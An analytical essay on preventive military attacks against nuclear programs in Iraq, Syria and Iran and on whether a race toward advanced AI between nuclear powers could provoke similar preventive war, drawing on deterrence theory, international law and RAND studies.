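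Israel first tried to delay Iraq's reactor project through diplomatic pressure, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis written 23 years after the raid. Menachem Begin's government then argued that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs to use against Israel, and that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On this reasoning, the last acceptable moment to attack came years before Iraq could have had a bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981.

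Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid (UN Security Council voting record, 1981). *Resolution 487* (UN Security Council, 1981) noted that the IAEA had found its inspections in Iraq satisfactory and that Israel itself had not joined the treaty. It called on Israel not to carry out or threaten such attacks again, and considered Iraq entitled to compensation.

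Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Until then, Iraq's political drive toward a weapon had been "inconsistent at best", as her article is quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new program was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Saddam Hussein had committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the country's main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

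Others think the raid gained valuable time. Duck of Minerva, a politics blog, quotes the verdict that it halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out". Iraq never got a bomb, but crediting the raid for this overlooks the 1991 Gulf War, which Iraq provoked by invading Kuwait, and the inspectors who dismantled the program afterward.

How much time Israel gained depends partly on how useful the reactor would have been. Dan Reiter, an American political scientist, argued that it was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. According to The National Interest, the IAEA later judged that visual checks and careful accounting would have exposed an attempt. If so, the raid seems a poor exchange, because it destroyed a route to the bomb that Iraq could hardly have hidden, and Iraq replaced it with a secret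 one. But nobody can show what Saddam would have done without the raid, and he might have started a serious program anyway during his long war with Iran.

The raid also made later warnings less reliable. American analysts missed the hidden program in 1990, and their shock at finding it contributed to the mistaken estimate of 2002. Scott Silverstone, a professor at West Point, uses the raid to illustrate what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful military operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

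### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel obtained evidence that Syria had nearly finished building a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. In spring 2008, American intelligence officials said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. They believed Syria wanted plutonium for weapons, since the reactor had no power lines and was badly suited to research, but they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead.

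The second judgment determined American policy. When Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, he refused. Bush recalled in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons program. Israel itself destroyed the reactor on September 6.

Bush's standard was reasonable, but the evidence of intent was stronger than "low confidence" suggests. Syria had hidden its reactor from the IAEA, whereas Iraq had declared Osirak. Secrecy was a strong sign of a weapons program in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the same is probably true of reactors.

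Israel offered no legal justification, because it did not admit to the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely had. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor.

This is the best example of a preventive attack that worked. It was also an unusually easy case, since Syria's known program was mostly a single building that depended on foreign help. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so even a determined government would have had trouble restarting the program.

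### Iran's capability and intent before the strikes

Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been in 1981 or Syria in 2007. Under a 2015 agreement, it had limited its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one weapon. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and stopped allowing the agreement's extra inspections in 2021.

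In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. That was 32.3 kilograms more than on May 17. Iran was adding roughly one bomb's worth a month, though it still had to enrich the uranium further. Even research reactors can run on uranium enriched to 20%, so Iran had no obvious civilian need for this material.

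By contrast, the evidence of intent suggested that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. On March 25, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) reports her saying that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She also said people inside the regime were discussing nuclear weapons more openly. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said that in June 2025 the agency had no information indicating a systematic program to build a weapon.

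However, American confidence had slipped a little. In 2024 the intelligence agencies reported that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but later assessments omitted that statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Overall, the evidence fits hedging better than a purely civilian program or a rush to build a bomb.

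Few people disputed how much uranium Iran had. The dispute was over what its leaders meant to do with it.

### The case that Israel and the United States made

Israel explained its attack on Iran to the Security Council in a letter from its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, which its ambassador circulated as *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar wrote that "reliable intelligence", which he did not describe, had confirmed in recent months that Iran had significantly accelerated its clandestine efforts to develop nuclear weapons. He also cited Iran's plan to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years and the IAEA board's decision, the day before the attack, that Iran was violating its inspection agreement.

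As evidence of intent, Sa'ar quoted Khamenei, who had said less than a month earlier that Israel was a cancerous tumor that "must be eradicated and it will be". He also pointed to the armed groups Iran supported around Israel and the hundreds of missiles it had fired at Israel in 2024. He concluded that Israel had acted in the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

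American officials relied even more on Iran's past. In *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), the US Mission to the UN cited more than four decades of attacks and threats. It argued that this record left "no basis to believe" Iran's claims of peaceful intentions, and that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume Iran would never use a nuclear device. But it did not claim that Iran had decided to build one. It wrote of a "potential nuclear device" and of Iran's "potential development" of a weapon, which is consistent with Gabbard's Senate testimony in March.

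Iran's hostility to Israel was weak evidence of a new decision, because Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, including the years since 2003 when American agencies thought the weapons program was suspended. As Bick and Potter cautioned, leaders' public statements are a poor guide to timing. Israel's claim about accelerated weapons work would have been much stronger evidence if others had been able to check it.

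### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed nuclear and military sites from June 13 to June 24 and killed several nuclear scientists. On June 22 the United States joined the attack, striking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in its three declared enrichment plants. Using satellite images, the IAEA reported extensive damage to the underground halls at Natanz and expected very significant damage at Fordow. The attackers also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts.

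Officials soon disagreed about the results. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, an official told CNN that an early Defense Intelligence Agency report judged that the American strikes had set Iran back by only "maybe a few months". Fortune (2025) carried a similar account that the plants were significantly damaged but not totally destroyed. Trump rejected the agency's report and insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the program.

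People who disagreed about what the attacks on Iran's nuclear program achieved were partly talking about different things. A country's nuclear program consists of plants, material and people who know how to use them. Iran lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but apparently kept much of the uranium it had already enriched, which had taken years of work.

By the following spring, American intelligence estimated a longer delay than the one in the early report. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service with those in Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

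| When the estimate applied | Time to enrich uranium for one bomb | Time to make the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 agreement | At least a year | About a year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as a week | About a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than a week | 3 to 6 months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | Not published | 9 to 12 months |
| May 2026 | Not published | 9 to 12 months |

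These estimates may rest on different assumptions, but the last three rows suggest that the strikes added about six months. The 2015 agreement had lengthened the first step by much more. That step would have taken about a year under the agreement, compared with about a week in 2022, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying. But the agreement's main limits would have started to expire in January 2026, so the longer delay would not have lasted forever.

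Like any breakout time, these figures are measured from a decision to build a weapon, so the passing of a year does not by itself mean that Iran had one in June 2026.

### What outsiders can no longer see

The attacks also ended most of the inspections that had supplied the capability estimates. IAEA inspectors visited Fordow on June 10 and one of the Natanz plants on June 11. On June 12 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on June 13, the day the bombing began. The agency pulled its inspectors out of Iran by the end of the month for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In its September report, the IAEA acknowledged that it could no longer say where the enriched uranium was.

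The loss matters because a longer breakout time helps other governments only if they notice the breakout:

Time left to respond = time Iran needs − time before outsiders notice

The strikes may have lengthened the time Iran needs to build a bomb and still shortened the warning other governments would get. As an invented example, suppose that Iran needed five months before the strikes and inspectors would have noticed within one, leaving other governments four months to respond. If Iran now needs eleven months but could work in an unknown tunnel for eight before anyone noticed, those governments would have only three. American officials said in 2024 that their intelligence agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. If that is still true, the strikes lengthened the warning. But the United States knew less than it thought about Iraq's nuclear work after an attack in 1981 drove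 that work out of sight.

### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, during negotiations over its nuclear program. They killed Khamenei and began a much larger war. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, justified the attack to the Security Council as self-defense and collective self-defense of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*).

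Trump said that Iran posed an imminent threat and had been weeks away from a nuclear bomb. The intelligence agencies did not support this. In written testimony that March, Gabbard said Iran had made "no efforts" since June 2025 to rebuild its uranium enrichment capability. She left the passage out when she spoke, telling senators she was short of time (Nextgov, *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections*, 2026). One of her senior aides resigned, denying that there had been an imminent threat (Free Malaysia Today, *US intelligence confirms Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment*, 2026).

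Her agencies' annual assessment did say that Iran had been "intending to try to recover" from the damage. In the spring of 2025, American analysts had seen a large capability but no decision to use it for a weapon. In 2026 they thought Iran wanted to rebuild but saw no sign that it had begun.

Supporters of the war argued from capability. In a memo, the House Republican Policy Committee cited American negotiator Steve Witkoff's claim that Iranian officials had spoken of having 460 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran could enrich to weapons grade in seven to ten days. The committee also noted that Iran had turned down an offer of free reactor fuel. The refusal is some evidence of hedging, since free fuel would have met a civilian need. The estimate of seven to ten days is less persuasive because Iran would need working centrifuges, and American and Iranian officials have said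 that it had not resumed enrichment.

The new war did little to change American intelligence's estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. Reuters reported in May that after two months of fighting the estimate was still nine months to a year, partly because the attackers had concentrated on conventional targets. Meanwhile, Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The second attack was far more destructive than the first and produced no measurable delay, so it is hard to justify under the cost-loss rule.

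It may also have made Iran's intentions harder to judge. American agencies had relied heavily on the fact that Khamenei had not restarted the program he suspended in 2003. His son and successor, Mojtaba, has no comparable record. Iranian officials still deny wanting a weapon, and in a memorandum with the United States in June 2026 Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop one. But Iran has now been attacked twice, and its leaders could reasonably conclude that a finished bomb might have deterred both attacks.

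### The missing uranium

Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. In July, i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026) reported that American officials also thought most of it was buried. The IAEA believes the uranium is still in Iran, with about half of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan, but has been unable to confirm this.

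The June memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute the uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Fighting resumed in July before anyone had diluted it. On November 11, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, saying that Iran would not send "a single atom" of it abroad. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but the American blockade of Iran's ports continued.

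Inspectors still cannot enter Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* on November 19 that the only site they visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it was about to inspect when the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

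Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's refusal to disclose its uranium's location is suspicious, but less so than it would have been before 2025, because officials who only feared another air raid would also want to keep it secret.

### Which programs do states attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The attacks that were only considered include American plans against China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann found more than a dozen cases of both kinds since 1941.

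Fuhrmann and Kreps compared these cases with the many others in which governments did not discuss an attack. Governments were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had conflicting foreign policies. The risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

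These results suggest that capability alone rarely leads to an attack. Japan has been able to build nuclear weapons for decades, and no state has attacked it. Attackers seem to combine the capability with a judgment about the government that holds it, much as in Singer's formula, but they often base that judgment on old conflicts instead of evidence that the government has decided to build a weapon.

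The data may omit some attacks that leaders considered, because governments keep many discarded war plans secret. Considering an attack is also very different from carrying one out. Several of the attacks in the period came during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as Iraq's bombing of the unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. The data end before the attacks on Syria and Iran, but both fit the pattern because Israel had a long history of conflict with each country.

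Whether bombing delays a program, a question Kreps and Fuhrmann took up separately in *Attacking the Atom*, is harder to study because it requires estimating what the target would have done without an attack. Governments also choose to bomb the programs that frighten them most. If those programs later advance, the bombing may have provoked their leaders, or the leaders may have been unusually determined from the start. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that attacks can temporarily halt a program but may make matters worse if the target already has advanced nuclear skills. It also warns that a program can go underground while the attacker feels falsely secure. Iraq's history supports that warning, Syria's does not, and it is too early to tell about Iran.

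### Why the law treats preventive attack differently

The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states, with narrow exceptions. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Middle East Eye summarizes three readings of this right described by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic. On the strictest reading, a state may respond only once an attack has begun. A middle reading also permits pre-emptive force against an imminent attack. The broadest reading would permit preventive attacks as well, especially against threats to a state's existence.

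Lawyers who take the middle view often cite the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces from Canada destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

The practical case for the middle view is that an enemy about to attack has usually revealed its intention, and its target has no time to try anything but force. A threat that may arise in several years leaves time for diplomacy, defenses and better intelligence, and the feared attack may never come. Both sides could also claim a general right of preventive attack. Iran could have invoked it against Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has repeatedly threatened to attack Iran.

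Israel's defenders argued that the threat from Iran was already imminent, rather than claiming a general right of preventive attack. JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, published a full version of the argument: Iran intended to annihilate Israel, its rapidly advancing program had brought it very close to being able to assemble nuclear weapons, and Israel had run out of peaceful alternatives and would soon lose the chance to stop Iran by force. On this view, a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the attack itself might be years away. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* also defended the operation as a lawful response to an imminent attack.

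This argument has some merit, because a country as small as Israel might not survive a nuclear attack, and a rule that made it wait for missiles on the launchpad would offer little protection. Begin had reasoned similarly about Osirak, where an attack would have been much more harmful once the reactor had started.

But capability and hostile words are not enough to support the argument. An analysis on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, accepted the last-opportunity test for the sake of argument and set two conditions for meeting it. Iran's leaders would have to be irrevocably committed to attacking Israel with a nuclear weapon once they had one, and the strikes would have to be the last feasible way to stop them. The analysis found no public evidence of either.

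The first condition is especially hard to meet. If Khamenei had not decided to build a bomb, as American intelligence believed, he can hardly have made an irrevocable decision to use one. He also did not say how or when he would carry out his threat to eradicate Israel. On the second condition, American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after Israel attacked. The two attackers bombed Iran again eight months later, so June 2025 was evidently not their last opportunity, although they could reply that the first strikes had preserved the later one.

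In a later statement circulated by the United Nations, Israel also argued that the operation took place "in the context of an ongoing armed conflict" with Iran. If the conflict from the 2024 missile exchanges had never legally ended, Israel might not have needed to show that a new attack was imminent. But the two countries had not fired directly at each other for months, and if war is defined that broadly, almost any long hostility could justify a surprise attack.

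The American case depended largely on Israel's, because the United States said it was defending Israel. In Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*, a lawyer who had helped draft earlier American Article 51 letters called the new one "legal lipstick". Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argued that the loss of the inspectors made the claims of necessity even more doubtful, because the strikes had left nobody able to account for the uranium. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) also concluded that the strikes were not lawful self-defense, though the institute published the opposing argument as well.

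Iran cited Resolution 487 in its reply to the American letter (United Nations, 2025). The United States had voted for that resolution in 1981, after Israel bombed a reactor that had never run.

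## Could AI capability alone provoke a preventive attack?

In theory, AI capability alone could provoke a preventive attack, even if the attacker knows that its rival means no harm. A state that expects a rival to become much stronger has a reason to fight early, whatever the rival wants today. The governments that bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, however, had a long history of conflict with their targets. Whether AI would lead to an actual attack is less clear. The two countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and several specialists who have studied the question think a war over AI is unlikely unless leaders come to believe the boldest claims about the technology.

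### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this reason for fighting early the commitment problem. James Fearon described it in 1995 as one explanation of why rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Robert Powell later explained how large and rapid shifts in power can cause such wars.

Suppose an established power and a rising power dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fought today, the established power would have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses of 10. The established power therefore expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the rising power expects 40 − 10 = 30. In five years, the rising power's AI will have cut the established power's chance of winning to 20%. The rising power could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would have no reason to accept a settlement that left the other side more than 30. The established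 power attacks now because it expects 50 from a war today and at most 30 from a settlement later.

Both countries would do better with a deal that gave the rising power 45 and its neighbor 55 forever than with a war today. But in five years the rising power could get 70 by fighting, and nobody could hold it to the deal. Its present leaders may be sincere, but they can change their minds or lose office, and their successors would inherit the stronger army.

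The problem arises only when the shift in power is large. In this example, the established power's chance of winning falls by 40 percentage points, a loss worth 40, while a war would cost the two sides a total of 20. If the chance fell only to 45%, the established power could still get up to 55 in a later settlement and would have no reason to fight. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes the choice as a costly war on good terms or a less costly peace on bad terms. The rising power could also offer something valuable immediately, but a large enough shift might outweigh anything it has to give.

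This is the strongest theoretical reason for reacting to capability alone. An intent-based analyst may be right that the rival's current leaders have no hostile plans, but the danger could come from future leaders. The argument still depends on intent, because it assumes that a stronger rival would take whatever it could get. Britain did not attack the United States when the American economy overtook its own in the late nineteenth century, probably in part because few British leaders expected the Americans to threaten Britain's survival.

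Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubted that any American promise could bind a future United States that no longer had to fear foreign pressure. One possible exception was AI models built to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a model without this rule. Other countries would still have to verify that the models had the rule and that nobody could remove it.

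### What would make leaders attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could create this kind of pressure. They defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and studied its political effects rather than whether anyone could build it. RAND, an American research organization, published the final version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

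The study's final text identifies four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. One is the shift in power that leaders expect. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. But if AI can rapidly improve itself and transform a military before others can respond, that country may feel it has to act now. Fearon's point that building factories and training forces takes time is therefore also a reason to expect less pressure for war.

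Another variable is how well an attack would work, including how long it would hold the rival back. Iraq pursued a secret nuclear program after the Osirak raid, which shows that a successful strike may not hold a rival back for long. The study also considers the downsides of attacking. The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, where conflict means either war or extreme demands by a stronger rival.

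A simple formula, which is not from the study, shows how the four variables work together. An attack looks worthwhile to leaders if:

Loss from the shift × chance that the rival exploits it × chance that the attack works > cost of the attack

In the territorial example, the established power's share would fall from about 60 to about 20, a loss of 40. If its leaders see a 50% chance that the rival would exploit its new strength and an 80% chance that an attack would prevent the shift, they expect an attack to save 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16. If they expect losses of 10 from fighting, an attack then looks worthwhile. If they give the attack only a 30% chance of working, they expect to save 6 and should not attack. If the rival has nuclear weapons and fighting would bring losses of 200, they should not attack even if they are certain that the rival would exploit its strength and that the attack would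 work.

Burdette and Demelash concluded that a preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and even more likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. These beliefs all increase the expected loss in the formula. After examining three scenarios, the two researchers judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. No country has gone to war over AGI, so they based this judgment on political theory and older conflicts.

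They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might use it to make an attack cheaper or more effective. The weaker country has more to fear, but without AGI it would have to start a war based on a forecast. If the United States got AGI first, a warning that China was catching up would go to the government more tempted to attack.

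### AI as a target

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed their nuclear sites, but an attack on a leading American or Chinese AI program would risk nuclear war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) found it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Training an AI model looks much more harmless than enriching uranium to 60%.

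An attack might also achieve less, because destroying a data center would not destroy a model if its owner kept a copy elsewhere, and the staff would still know how to train another. Much of Iran's enriched uranium apparently survived the bombing in a similar way. But chips are harder to copy than files, and Delaney points out that computing power is still very centralized and would take a lot of time and money to protect. Force might therefore delay a model a rival has not yet trained, but it would do little about one that already exists, so a frightened government would have to act early and on weaker evidence, as Israel did at Osirak.

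Private companies own the leading American data centers and also use them to serve ordinary customers. An attack might therefore do much more economic damage than the attacker intended and provoke stronger retaliation. A rival may also struggle to tell a company's plan for a better product from a government's attempt to gain military dominance. If the American government wanted to promise restraint, it would have to make several competing companies keep the promise.

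Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But it was already at war with the United States, and neither country it hit has nuclear weapons, so the bombing is little evidence that a government would start a war over AI.

A war over AI might also begin in Taiwan, which China claims and which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

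### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of attack could make the AI race safer. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every government would know this, none would try. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that the three combined this threat with efforts to keep AI from terrorists and to remain competitive.

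They predicted that governments already faced something like this threat, and recommended that governments make it more stable. Delaney tested the prediction by dividing it into three steps and estimating the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
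| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | About 60% | China might fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American leaders might think China was bluffing |

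Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25% chance that the threat would work as predicted. The same estimates imply about a 17% chance that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would not back down. The estimates are one person's judgments, but they show that a policy meant to prevent a war could lead to one fairly often.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by three RAND researchers, criticized the proposal. Mazarr later restated its main objections. He argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat was not credible. He also argued that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there was no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also respond to the threat by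 racing faster to finish before anyone could stop it.

For warning, the most important problem is that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Under MAIM, analysts would have to recognize from outside that a rival was close to superintelligence, although they may be unable to test its best models. Delaney notes that even AI speeding up its own development could be a gradual process, so it may not provide a clear line. A false alarm could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Delaney counters that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would.

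Mazarr's best objection is that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. The superpowers were relatively safe because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to strike first.

In AI Frontiers, the proposal's defenders answered several critics, including some who doubted that governments would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. They replied that intelligence services and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. This is a good reason to expect espionage and some sabotage, but much weaker evidence that the sabotage would stop a national AI program or that the target would accept the loss quietly. Wildeford took the skeptical side in *Mutual sabotage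 of AI probably won't work*.

### Would AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

Much of the case for an early attack depends on the belief that AI could give one country power over everyone else, including nuclear-armed rivals. Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile fired in return. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer networks. Even a country with a much stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

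If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would be in much less danger than the commitment problem implies. It might lose influence and markets, but it could still refuse any demand that threatened its survival.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about conventional war. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception and on a huge gamble that the French and British would not discover the plan in time. A superintelligent general might find the best plan available, but that plan could still fail. In Ukraine, each side has quickly found ways to counter the other's drones. Weisiger also points out that the United States had overwhelming military power in Iraq and Afghanistan and still could not impose the governments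 it wanted.

Weisiger concludes that the first country with AGI would gain less than many people expect, and that preventive wars should be unlikely if leaders understand this. He admits he cannot judge how soon AGI might arrive. His historical examples are persuasive about AI that improves existing armies, but less so about AI that invents new kinds of weapons.

Rendall and colleagues accept that such limits may not hold for superintelligence. They compare people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But they give reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical, and an attack might fail to stop a rival's program. The first reason may already be weakening. They quote President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins", and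 they think the use of AI coding agents in AI development may be an early stage of self-improvement.

Their main counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to remove missiles that threatened to change the balance of power. A government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the earlier formula, leaders who valued their country's survival at 1,000 would expect an attack to save 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 400, so even an attack that did 200 in harm would look worthwhile. But this reasoning has the same flaw as Cheney's one percent doctrine, because a nuclear war would also threaten the country's survival.

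Besides war, the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper names two other dangers of racing to superintelligence: a country could lose the race, or everyone could lose control of the AI. The risk of losing control gives governments a reason to fear a rival's superintelligence even if they fully trust the rival's leaders, because the AI might not do what those leaders want. This risk could strengthen the case for an attack, but it also gives the rival its own reason to slow down. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

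### Leaders' beliefs and a long period of uncertainty

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Fearon may be correct that nuclear weapons would survive AGI, but a president who thought a rival was about to neutralize them might still order an attack.

A series of RAND exercises gives this argument limited support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants recommended ways for the American government to respond to the arrival of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.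 People in an exercise do not have to live with the results of a war, so they may be bolder than real leaders. But the exercises suggest that two advisers could recommend very different policies in response to the same capability because they define "AGI" differently.

In mathematical models, the same pressure can arise without any mistaken beliefs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modeled the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation gave the highest economic growth, but both countries ended up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first made the situation less stable. Playing the game repeatedly also made it less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation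 could become possible once the model included dangers to both countries, such as AI that escapes human control. These results follow from the payoffs in the model, so they show how a race could go wrong, not how likely that is.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives. If that period is long, governments will have many chances to misjudge each other's abilities and plans. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because everyone would learn sooner what AI can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the same volume. He thinks racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable.

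Kreps's argument also conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's finding that rapid change makes attacks more likely. Leaders have more chances to misjudge a rival in a slow race, but they have a stronger motive to act on any one judgment in a fast race. Openness might reduce both dangers, but it is the part of Kreps's proposal least likely to happen in a race. AI progress in 2026 has been very fast but not transparent, because developers keep some of their best models private.

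Mazarr is more optimistic because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance. Progress this year has been uneven, with mathematics far ahead of laboratory science. According to most of the reports he cites, Chinese officials also see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, decisive defeat. He warns that this could change if AI crossed some dramatic threshold.

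Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI program. A government can make the attack unlikely to succeed by protecting, hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works poorly if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. Or it can reassure its rival, for instance by sharing information or technology, so that peace looks better than war.

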